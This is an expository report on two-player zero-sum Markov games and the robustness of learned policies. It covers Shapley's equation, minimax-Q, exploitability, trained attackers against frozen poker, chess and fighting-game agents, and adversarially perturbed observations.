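# Two-Player Adversarial Markov Games and the Robustness of Learned Policies

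## Decision problems with one agent and with two

A two-player adversarial Markov game is a mathematical model of two decision-makers who act in the same changing world and have opposite goals. It belongs to game theory and to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers use the model to train programs for board games, poker and simulated sports, and to find out how badly a trained program can fail when somebody tries to make it fail.

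The more common model in reinforcement learning has a single decision-maker and treats everything else, including other people and programs, as part of the environment. A robot controller or a Go program can be modeled with either one agent or two. The choice determines what counts as an attack, how to train against it, and what a claim of "robustness" means.

### One agent

The single-agent model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

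A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network. Its value is the discounted reward it can expect to collect from a given starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

The best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which ties the worth of a state to the worth of the states that can follow it:

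$$V^*(s)=\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works this out for a slippery corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The reward is 1 for entering the last cell and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. For the middle cell, the equation is $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9\,V$, so $V$ is about 0.976. The first cell has a value of about 0.857. Larger problems can be solved by value iteration, which starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a single solution.

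An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that never randomises. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a short proof. Consider a policy that chooses, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Its value solves the equation, and the equation has only one solution, so the policy earns $V^*$. A policy that randomises or depends on the whole past cannot do better, because an average over several actions never exceeds the best of them, and the same argument applies at every later step.

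### A second agent

A two-player Markov game, also called a stochastic game, keeps the states and the discount factor but gives each of two players a set of actions. Both players see the state and choose at the same moment, and the next state and each player's reward depend on both choices. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. A single reward function is then enough, since player 1 tries to raise the reward and player 2 tries to lower it. An MDP is the special case in which the second player has only one action in every state.

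The smallest useful example has one state and lasts one round. A runner tries to get past a guard by going left or right, while the guard picks a side to cover. The runner's reward is 1 for getting past on the left, 0.5 for getting past on the right, and 0 if blocked. The guard's reward is the negative of the runner's.

| Runner's reward | Guard covers left | Guard covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | 0 | 1 |
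| Runner goes right | 0.5 | 0 |

A table like this is a matrix game. A runner who always goes left, or always goes right, earns nothing once the guard knows it. Suppose instead that the runner goes left with probability $p$. The runner then expects $(1-p)/2$ if the guard covers left and $p$ if the guard covers right. An opposed guard picks the side that gives the runner less. The runner maximizes this smaller payoff by making the two equal, at $p = 1/3$, and then expects 1/3 whatever the guard does.

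The guard can make the same calculation. Covering left with probability $q$ gives the runner $1-q$ on the left and $q/2$ on the right, which are equal at $q = 2/3$. The runner then gets 1/3 on either side and cannot do better. The runner should use the more rewarding side less often, as the guard covers that side more.

The game's minimax value is 1/3, the highest expected reward the runner can guarantee whatever the guard does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both players may randomise in a finite zero-sum matrix game, the most player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest expected reward to which player 2 can limit player 1. Without randomising, the runner in this game can guarantee only 0, and the guard can limit the runner only to 0.5.

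A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against a fixed opponent. Against a guard who tosses a fair coin, the runner's best response is to go left every time. This earns 0.5, more than the minimax value of 1/3, but only while the guard keeps tossing the coin. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In the runner's game, the only equilibrium has the runner go left with probability 1/3 and the guard cover left with probability 2/3. In two-player zero-sum games, a policy is part of an equilibrium exactly when it guarantees the minimax value.

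The example also shows why the single-agent theorem about deterministic policies fails with two agents. Against a fixed guard, the runner's expected reward is a straight line in $p$, so it is highest at one of the ends, where the runner does not randomise. Against a guard who responds to the runner's policy, their expected reward is the lower of two lines, one rising and one falling, so it is highest between the ends, where the runner randomises. The runner needs to randomise in this example because the players choose simultaneously. When players alternate and see everything, as in chess or Go, some deterministic policy does as well as any other. Poker players also take turns, but they need to randomise because their cards are hidden.

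### Shapley's equation

The Markov game is older than the MDP. Shapley introduced it in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call it the first general dynamic model of a game. In place of a discount factor, Shapley's version had a non-zero chance of ending at every step, whatever the players did (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). The two have much the same effect, since one can read $\gamma$ as the probability that play continues.

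With discounting, the value of a zero-sum Markov game satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi_1(s)}\;\min_{\pi_2(s)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,o,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

where player 1 draws action $a$ from $\pi_1(s)$ and player 2 draws action $o$ from $\pi_2(s)$. Only one thing has changed from the Bellman equation. In place of the largest entry in a list of actions stands the value of a matrix game. Each state has its own table like the runner's, except that a cell holds the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever play goes next.

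A two-player zero-sum Markov game keeps the convenient properties of an MDP, except that optimal policies may need to be randomized. Changing each entry of a payoff matrix by at most $\epsilon$ changes the value of the matrix game by at most $\epsilon$, so value iteration still shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ at every sweep. The value function is unique, and both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state.

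Garrido-Merchán gives a two-state game small enough to solve by hand. Play alternates between the states whatever the players do, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In state 0, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. This matrix game has value 0. The matrix game in state 1 has rows (0, 3) and (2, −1) and value 1. Shapley's equation therefore reduces to $V(0)=0.9\,V(1)$ and $V(1)=1+0.9\,V(0)$, so $V(0)\approx 4.74$ and $V(1)\approx 5.26$.

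Now suppose that player 1 picks the first action 80% of the time in both states, and that player 2 picks its first action 25% of the time. Starting from state 0, player 1 collects 6.71, well above the value of the game. If player 2 switches to a best response, player 1 collects −1.26 with the same policy. The score from a match depends on both policies, so one has to vary the opponent to learn anything about either policy alone.

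Shapley's model reached machine learning four decades later. In 1994, Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* proposed using it in place of the MDP wherever a learner faces an opponent who also adapts. Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, modifies Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the worth of each action in each state from experience. Minimax-Q keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ for each state and pair of actions, and updates it after each step towards the observed reward plus $\gamma V(s')$. It then uses linear programming to recompute $V(s)$ as the value of the matrix of estimates. The paper had no convergence proof, but Littman and Csaba Szepesvári supplied one later. Littman's *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* explains that he had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs, but later found out that Shapley's convergence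 result came first, so MDPs are better described as a restriction of Markov games.

### When the players' interests are not opposed

A game is general-sum if the two players' rewards need not be related. Stationary equilibria still exist, a result that *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits to Fink, but little else carries over. Suppose two people would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Garrido-Merchán finds three equilibria in this game, which give the opera-lover rewards of 2, 1 and 2/3. Knowing that a learning algorithm reached equilibrium therefore tells us very little about how well it did, and two players who each prepare for a different equilibrium may end up with nothing.

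The worst case is also somewhat less interesting in general-sum games. An opponent who minimises my reward is playing well in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game it may be giving up its own reward to hurt me, and there may be no reason to expect that. After several more papers on the general-sum case, Littman was still not sure that it "can be meaningfully solved". Work on robustness mostly avoids the difficulty by assuming that the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, which makes the game zero-sum whatever real attackers want.

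### Exploitability

For a zero-sum game there is a natural measure of how far a policy falls short. The exploitability of player 1's policy is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1)=v^*-\min_{\pi_2}V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

where $v^*$ is the minimax value and $V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is player 1's expected reward when the two policies meet. It is zero for a policy that guarantees the minimax value and positive for any other. A runner who goes left every time has exploitability 1/3. One who tosses a fair coin earns 1/4 at worst and has exploitability 1/12. In the two-state game above, the policy that looked so good at 6.71 has exploitability 6 from the same starting state.

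Papers define exploitability differently. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it for each player separately, as this report does. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds the two players' shortfalls, and *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages them. Published figures for the same policies can therefore differ by a factor of two.

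Littman's experiment illustrates the measure with a game in which two players on a four-by-five grid try to carry a ball into each other's goal. They move at the same time, and a defender who stands in the right place takes the ball, so a clever defender can block any deterministic attack forever. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, each for a million steps. For each algorithm, one policy trained against a random opponent and the other against a second learner of the same kind. Each policy then played a random opponent, a simple hand-written policy, and a "challenger" trained specifically to beat it while it stayed fixed.

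| Games won (%) | Minimax-Q, trained on random | Minimax-Q, trained on a learner | Q-learning, trained on random | Q-learning, trained on a learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against random play | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Against hand-written policy | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Against own challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four policies did about equally well against random opponents. One of the Q-learners did best against the hand-written opponent, which Littman put down to luck because the policy had happened on a perfect defence against that particular opponent. Its challenger then beat it in every completed game. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even against any opponent, since the game is fair, but they did not. Littman attributed this to the algorithm needing more than a million steps to converge.

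Timbers and colleagues found a similar gap in Leduc poker, a miniature game used for research. An agent they trained with a standard reinforcement learning method lost by only 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium player, but its shortfalls as first and second player added up to 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random.

Leduc is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, but most full-scale games are not, because finding a true best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. Timbers and colleagues give about $10^{14}$ decision points for two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the calculation is barely feasible, about $10^{160}$ for the no-limit version, and about $10^{170}$ for Go. Researchers therefore train an attacker instead and report how well it does, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the policy has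 a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was not good enough.

A second problem is that exploitability, even when calculated exactly, does not measure how hard a policy's weaknesses are to find. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that resigns on the first move are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training the attacker needed.

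### Three ways to score the same policy

"Robust" can refer to at least two different worst cases, and both differ from the average that ordinary training maximises.

Average-case performance is expected reward under a fixed distribution of conditions. Worst-case performance over a perturbation set is the lowest expected reward when an adversary may make limited changes to the agent's observations, its actions or the transitions. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the two measures favor different actions. Action A leads to a state worth 10 with a probability known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9, action B leads there with probability exactly 0.7, and failure is worth 0. A is worth 7.5 at the midpoint of its range, compared with 7 for B, but only 6 at the low end, so an agent that maximizes worst-case reward picks B. An MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within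 some range is a robust MDP.

A policy's worst-case performance over opponents is its lowest expected reward against any policy the other player could follow. The opponent is limited only by the rules of the game, so it may make any legal move, however strange, whereas a perturbation set is limited by a number that a researcher picks.

The runner's game can illustrate all three. Suppose that guards cover the left side half the time on average. A runner who treats the guard as part of the environment might allow for a modest error in that figure and plan for anywhere from 40% to 60%, but one who treats the guard as an opponent must allow for anything the guard might do.

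| Runner's expected reward | Guard covers left 50% of the time | Worst guard between 40% and 60% | Worst guard of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Left with probability 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The ranking in the last column is the reverse of the ranking in the first two. A runner who always goes left does best of the three both on average and under the modest perturbation, but loses everything to a guard who has worked out the habit. The minimax runner ranks first against that guard and last in the other two columns. In exchange for its guarantee, it gives up a third of the reward available against ordinary guards.

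### What the attacker knows

How easily a guard works out the habit depends on access. The victim is the policy under attack, which is normally held fixed while the attacker trains. An attacker with black-box access can only watch the victim act, in practice by playing against it many times. Grey-box access also lets the attacker query the victim's network on inputs of the attacker's choosing, including situations that have not come up in play. With white-box access, the attacker can read the network's weights, and so can also calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output. Usage varies, and some authors call any attack that doesn't use the weights "black-box", even if it makes queries. The attack by Timbers and colleagues is grey-box in the sense used here, because its search queries the frozen victim's policy at positions the attacker is only considering.

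An attacker's access to a policy is separate from what the attacker may do. A white-box attacker in a board game still has to make legal moves, and a black-box attacker may have the power to corrupt a camera image. More access makes a weakness easier to find but does not create one. A guard who reads in the runner's notes that $p$ is 1/3 still cannot push the runner below 1/3, as long as the guard does not see how the coin lands. A runner with any other $p$ relies partly on keeping it secret, and a guard who watches enough runs will learn it.

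## What happens when one player's policy is fixed

When one player's policy in a two-player Markov game is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary MDP. Attackers rely on this when they train against a deployed program, and so do designers who treat the people and other programs around a robot as part of its environment. How well the resulting policy works depends on whether the other player's policy actually stays fixed.

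### From a game to an MDP

Suppose that player 2 follows a fixed policy $\pi_2$, which gives the probability of each action $o$ in each state $s$. Only the rule is fixed, so player 2 may still toss coins. When player 1 takes action $a$, player 2 draws $o$ from $\pi_2(o \mid s)$, and the game then draws the next state from $P(s' \mid s,a,o)$. Player 1 has no influence over the first draw, whose probabilities depend only on $s$. The two draws can therefore be merged into one:

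$$P_{\pi_2}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{o}\pi_2(o\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,o)$$

The same averaging works for the reward:

$$r_{\pi_2}(s,a)=\sum_{o}\pi_2(o\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,o)\,r(s,a,o,s')$$

Both quantities depend only on player 1's action and the present state, so they define an MDP with the same states and discount factor as the game. Its Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r_{\pi_2}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\pi_2}(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

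Fixing player 2's policy $\pi_2$ replaces the minimum over player 2's choices in Shapley's equation with an average. A policy that solves the resulting MDP earns as much as possible against $\pi_2$, so it is a best response. Garrido-Merchán states the result for any number of fixed opponents.

An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so there is always a deterministic best response to a fixed opponent. This makes an attacker's task easier, but it also means that training against a fixed opponent won't reliably produce a policy that randomises, as the runner's must to be robust.

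### Attackers and designers

In an attack, the frozen player is the victim. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used the reduction in *Adversarial Policies* to train opponents against simulated robots. They justify assuming a fixed victim by noting that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the model also lets an attacker train against a policy that doesn't change. Even an attacker who knows the physics of the game perfectly doesn't know the transition probabilities of its own MDP, because they depend on the victim's policy, which a black-box attacker can only sample by playing. The attacker therefore has to learn from experience, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to do.

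The designer of an agent treats every other player's policy as fixed. Littman called this view "solipsistic" because other agents can only be part of the environment and so cannot change their behavior.

An agent that treats the other players as part of its environment does well when they don't adapt. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) applies this idea to two-player poker. Fixing the opponent's policy leaves a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state because the opponent's cards are hidden. Each opponent produces a different POMDP, so the agent reads the record of earlier hands to work out which one it is in. It was trained partly against hand-written weak players who never adapt. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blind (the standard unit of betting) per hand from such players, while a similar agent trained only against a league of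 its own past versions won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker, which is smaller still, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03.

### A runner who can try again

In an extended version of the runner-and-guard game, a blocked runner can try again. Getting past the guard still earns 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and ends the game. A block earns nothing and sends the runner back to the start, with a discount factor of 0.9 for each retry.

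Suppose that the guard's record shows each side covered half the time, and that the runner's designer takes this as a fact about the environment. A runner who always goes left then has a value of

$$V = 0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0.9\,V$$

so $V$ is about 0.909. Going right once and then returning to the left would be worth $0.25 + 0.45 \times 0.909$, or about 0.659, so "always left" solves the MDP. A guard who responds to this policy covers left every time. The runner never gets through and earns 0.

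To find what the runner can guarantee, put the worth of another attempt into the payoff table and apply Shapley's equation.

| Runner's reward plus future | Guard covers left | Guard covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | $0.9V$ | 1 |
| Runner goes right | 0.5 | $0.9V$ |

If the runner goes left with probability $p$, the guard has no preference between the sides when

$$0.9V p + 0.5(1-p) = p + 0.9V(1-p)$$

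and both sides of this equation must equal $V$. Eliminating $p$ leaves $1.98V^2 - 3V + 1 = 0$. One root is about 1.02, more than the runner could ever earn. The other is about 0.495, which is the value of the game, and it gives a $p$ of about 0.089.

The runner should go left only about 9% of the time, compared with a third of the time in the one-round game. A block on the right now reduces the runner's payoff only from 0.5 to about 0.446, which is the value of the next attempt ($0.9 \times 0.495$). The guard therefore gains little by covering the right, and a small risk of a run on the left is enough to deter it from doing so.

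| Runner's policy | Against a guard who tosses a fair coin | Against the worst guard | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.909 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Fair coin | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.041 |
| Left with probability 1/3 | 0.606 | 0.476 | 0.019 |
| Left with probability 0.089 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |

"Always left" has an exploitability of about 0.495, the entire value of the game. But a runner can keep some of the gain from a careless guard and still be reasonably safe. Going left a third of the time lowers the runner's worst-case payoff by 0.019 and gains 0.11 against the coin-tosser.

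Training against a better guard would not have solved the designer's problem. The equilibrium guard covers left about 91% of the time, and against that guard the runner earns 0.495 with every policy, including "always left". An algorithm can therefore find a best response to the equilibrium guard and still produce a policy that earns nothing against a different guard. For the same reason, earning the game's value against an equilibrium player is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit.

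### Opponents who remember and opponents who learn

The derivation assumed that player 2's next action depends only on the current state. A guard who tosses a coin on the first attempt, and afterwards covers whichever side the runner tried last, violates this assumption. The assumption holds again if the runner adds the last attempt to the state. After a block on the left, the guard will cover left again, so the runner should go right and collect 0.5. The best plan is to start on the left and switch if blocked, which is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.725$, compared with 0.5 for always going left against this guard.

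Garrido-Merchán shows that the repair works for any opponent with a finite memory. The new state combines the old state with the opponent's memory, and if the player cannot see that memory, the problem is a POMDP. Most of the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked were recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next in a memory the attacker could not see. The formula for the attacker's MDP omits this memory, but the attacks still beat most of the victims.

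Memory can make the state space very large. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) recasts a repeated game between players who remember the last $M$ rounds as a Markov game whose state is the record of those rounds. With two actions per player, there are $4^M$ possible states, or about a million for ten rounds.

A more serious problem arises when the other player is learning. Its policy changes between episodes, so the averaged transitions and rewards change too, and so does the solution to the first player's Bellman equation. The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies. Suppose the runner and the guard take turns switching to a best response. The runner goes left, the guard covers left, the runner switches to the right, the guard follows, and the runner goes back to the left. This cycle repeats forever, even though each player solves its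 MDP correctly at every turn.

The same mistake can also hurt agents that share a goal. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents share a reward and each picks one of three actions. They receive 10 if both pick the first, 6 if both pick the second and 4 if both pick the third. Mixing the first and second gives them −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While the partner is still exploring at random, the three actions appear to be worth −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Two agents that each treat the other as part of the environment therefore settle on the third action and receive 4, whereas a single controller for both would easily have found the reward of 10.

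### What it costs to learn against an adaptive opponent

Theorists evaluate a learner by its regret, the reward it misses over many episodes compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. The usual version, external regret, assumes that the opponent would have done the same things whatever the learner did, which makes little sense if the opponent responds to the learner. For example, if a runner always goes right and keeps meeting a guard there, external regret counts the reward the runner would have gained by going left while the guard stayed on the right, even though the guard would have been waiting on the left too.

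Policy regret compares what the learner earned with what the best fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had responded to that policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, analyzed how policy regret grows under increasingly strict assumptions about the opponent's behavior. In their analysis, the opponent sees the learner's policies, possibly including the current one, and uses a response rule to choose its own policy for the episode.

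| Opponent | Policy regret over $T$ episodes |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory of past policies | Grows in proportion to $T$ in the worst case |
| Limited memory, but the response rule changes over time | Can grow exponentially with the length of an episode |
| Limited memory and a constant response rule | At least of the order of $T$ or $A^{HS}$, whichever is smaller |
| The same, and similar policies meet similar responses | Grows with $\sqrt{T}$ |
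| No memory and a constant response rule | That of an ordinary MDP |

If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner's average shortfall per episode never goes away. The proof uses an opponent who remembers the learner's policy from the first episode, so one early mistake can hurt the learner in every later episode. In the third row, $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $S$ the number of states, so $A^{HS}$ is the number of deterministic policies. The learner can do little better than try them all. With two actions, five states and ten steps, there are $2^{50}$ of them, about a million billion. Regret that grows with $\sqrt{T}$ is much better, because the average shortfall per episode halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples.

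Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, found that even external regret can be very hard to reduce. If a fixed opponent's actions depend only on the current state, the learner faces an ordinary MDP, but if they depend on the whole episode so far, regret can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a game with only a handful of states and actions. In their proof, the opponent's action determines the next state. Because the opponent remembers the whole episode, it can choose states that imitate any POMDP, including ones known to require exponentially many episodes to learn. Regret can be about as large against an opponent that switches at random among a few memoryless policies.

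Learning is easier if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for this setting whose regret, measured against the best policy that depends only on the current state, grows with the square root of the number of episodes. But if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve low regret, even when the learner knows the rules of the game and the opponent picks from a short, known list of policies.

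All these difficulties come from trying to take full advantage of an adaptive opponent, which is much more than a robust policy needs to do. Securing the minimax value is far easier. Liu and colleagues cite the R-max algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz, which gets close to that value on average against a possibly hostile opponent. Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider an opponent who always plays a best response to the learner's current policy, and find that a known algorithm keeps policy regret from growing faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Erratic and unforgiving opponents are harder to learn against than a perfectly hostile one, whose behavior is at least predictable.

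*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee to games in which the learner sees only part of the state. The opponent must have limited memory, and a small change in the learner's policy must produce only a small change in the opponent's response. The learner's observations must also be informative enough to identify the dynamics. The algorithm commits to one policy for a long stretch, because an opponent that remembers $m$ episodes settles into a constant response once it has seen the same policy $m$ times. A statistical test ends the stretch early if the data contradict the learner's model of the game.

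The opponent's memory then adds only a term that grows with the logarithm of $T$, although the main term also rises with the variety of responses the opponent might have. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ growth, even against a fixed opponent with no memory. The smoothness condition excludes some opponents, however. In the repeated runner's game, a best-responding guard covers right if the runner goes left 8% of the time, but covers left if the runner goes left 10% of the time. This abrupt switch violates the condition, so Arora's theorem does not apply to the guard.

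### Exact exploitability in small games

The reduction also makes exploitability measurable. A policy's worst opponent is the best response to it. Freezing the policy and solving the resulting MDP finds this response without testing every possible opponent.

In a small card game, a program can compute the best response to a frozen policy exactly. It works backwards from the ends of the game and, at each decision, weights the opponent's possible hidden cards by how likely they are given the frozen policy's bets so far. Timbers and colleagues point out that one can calculate the sum of both players' shortfalls without knowing the minimax value. In a zero-sum game, the two players' minimax values cancel, so the sum equals the total that the two best responses earn. For Leduc poker, the calculation takes about 30 microseconds per policy.

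In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and refine search programs for many games, then calculated the resulting programs' exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the bluffing game Liar's dice. The process had not selected for low exploitability. In Leduc, their best combination of components had an exploitability of 0.907, averaged over the two players. Adding a component that guesses the opponent's hidden cards from its actions raised this to 1.207, and in Liar's dice the same addition raised exploitability from 0.475 to 0.570.

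Li and colleagues' explanation is that a worst-case opponent can mislead the guess by acting deceptively. Murgoci and colleagues benefited from inferring their opponents' habits, but those opponents were not trying to deceive anyone. Inference from an opponent's past behavior is useful when the opponent's policy is fixed but can do harm when the opponent anticipates it.

### Learned attackers in large games

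In a large game, a trained attacker can give a very loose lower bound on exploitability. Suppose someone trains a guard against the always-left runner but stops when the guard covers left 95% of the time. The runner still collects 0.345, so the experiment shows only that the exploitability is at least 0.15, when the true figure is 0.495.

Timbers and colleagues combined learning with search. At each decision, their attacker samples hidden cards from the exact distribution implied by the victim's policy, then simulates how play might continue, with the frozen policy choosing the victim's moves. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the value of positions where the simulation stops. It learns from the results of the games.

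The researchers first tested the attacker in games where the exact value was known. Against an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, it found 93% of that value in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's dice. Against a player who acts at random in Leduc, it found only 86%, so even a tiny game and a weak opponent don't guarantee a tight bound.

They also compared the learned attacker with local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with a hand-written rule for judging poker positions. They used a simplified version of no-limit hold'em and victims simple enough to calculate exactly how much an attacker could win. Against a random player, the learned attacker won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds per game, and the older method won 5.69. Against a player who always calls, the learned attacker won 1.61 of a possible 2.33, and the older method won 2.31. The older method's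 rule assumes that the opponent always calls, which was true of this player. An attacker's assumptions can matter as much as its general strength, so it makes sense to try several attackers and report the largest bound.

Chess illustrates how hard it is to interpret a failed attack. The attacker learned to beat a chess agent after the agent had trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won a game against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. If they are right, the failure shows that the first win was hard to find, which is a long way from showing that the agent had no weakness. (The same method did beat a Go program.)

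Learned attacks also take a lot of computation. In Leduc, the learned attacker took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation. For chess and Go, the experiments used 68 specialised chips for a day.

### One-player and two-player training compared

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, measures how much more exploitable a policy is when its designer treats the opponent as part of the environment than when it is trained in the two-player game. The comparison uses FightLadder, a benchmark of fighting video games first released in 2024. Both sides play the same character in Street Fighter II.

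Ding trained the single-player policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against the hardest of the game's built-in opponents. These opponents are scripted, so they are part of the environment. Ding then used a policy pretrained this way as the starting point for five methods of two-player training. Two of the methods train a pair of policies against each other as both change, and the other three keep a population of earlier policies to train against. From each method, Ding took the policies with the highest ratings, froze them, and trained a new PPO attacker against each one until the attacker stopped improving. The table gives the attacker's win rate, averaged over three runs.

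| Training method | Attacker's win rate, victim on the left | Attacker's win rate, victim on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Single-player PPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Independent PPO (both players learn at once) | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Two-timescale (one player learns more slowly) | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play (past opponents, equally weighted) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Policy-space response oracles (past opponents, weighted by an equilibrium) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
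| League training (includes dedicated exploiters) | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The single-player policy was easier to exploit than every two-player policy except the one from fictitious self-play on the left. Ding concludes that two-player training can improve robustness, but the improvement is small. Because the game is symmetric, the attacker's win rate against an equilibrium policy would be at most about 0.5, and the lowest in the table is 0.88. On the left, the gaps between policies are only a few percentage points, about as large as the variation between runs.

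The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having a second player. The two-player policies started from a pretrained single-player policy and then trained for another 46 million to about 650 million steps. Some of the improvement may come from this extra training. A fairer control would have trained the single-player policy for the same number of additional steps against built-in opponents.

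Ding rated the two-player policies with the Elo system, which is used in chess to predict who will win a match, but the ratings were a poor guide to how exploitable the policies were. Among the policies playing on the left, the best league-trained one had a rating of 1682 and the best from independent PPO had 1082. That gap predicts that the league-trained policy would win about 97% of matches between them, yet trained attackers beat the two policies 94% and 96% of the time, respectively. Humans could also beat the policies fairly consistently by combining a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks, although the policies put up some resistance, such as blocking when a human attacked.

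## Threats to a policy modelled as a single agent

An MDP has no second player, so an attacker in this model has to tamper with the MDP. The attacker can change what the agent observes, what it does, or where its actions lead. For example, an attacker could falsify the satellite position reported to a self-driving car, nudge the steering wheel after the car's program has chosen an angle, or ice the road.

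An attacker with unlimited power over any of these would nearly always win, and nobody would learn much about the policy. Researchers therefore restrict the attacker to a perturbation set. The models also differ in who moves first and what the agent sees.

| What the attacker changes | Usual limit | Order of moves | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observation | Only states close to the true one | Attacker, then agent | The false state |
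| The chosen action | Only small or occasional changes | Agent, then attacker | The true state |
| The list of available actions | A maximum number of decisions, with at least one action left at each | Attacker, then agent | The true state and the shortened list |
| The transition probabilities | A set of plausible probabilities | Agent, then attacker, or both at once | The true state |

The attacker may know the policy in every case. An attacker who moves after the agent also knows which action the agent drew, while one who moves first knows only the probabilities. The order of moves therefore determines whether the agent can gain anything by randomising, as with the runner and the guard.

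### False observations

The standard model of false observations is the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Its only addition to an MDP is a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, which contains the states an adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. In experiments, $B(s)$ usually allows each number in the state description to change by at most some $\epsilon$.

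The adversary is a function $\nu$ that maps each state $s$ to a state $\nu(s)$ in $B(s)$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. For example, a false position reading can change how a car steers, but the car still moves from its true position.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\right]$$

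The false state $\hat s$ appears only in the policy, and the true state $s$ determines the transitions and rewards. The right-hand side is the Bellman operator for the worst adversary. It has a minimum where the ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum, because the agent's policy is fixed and only the adversary chooses.

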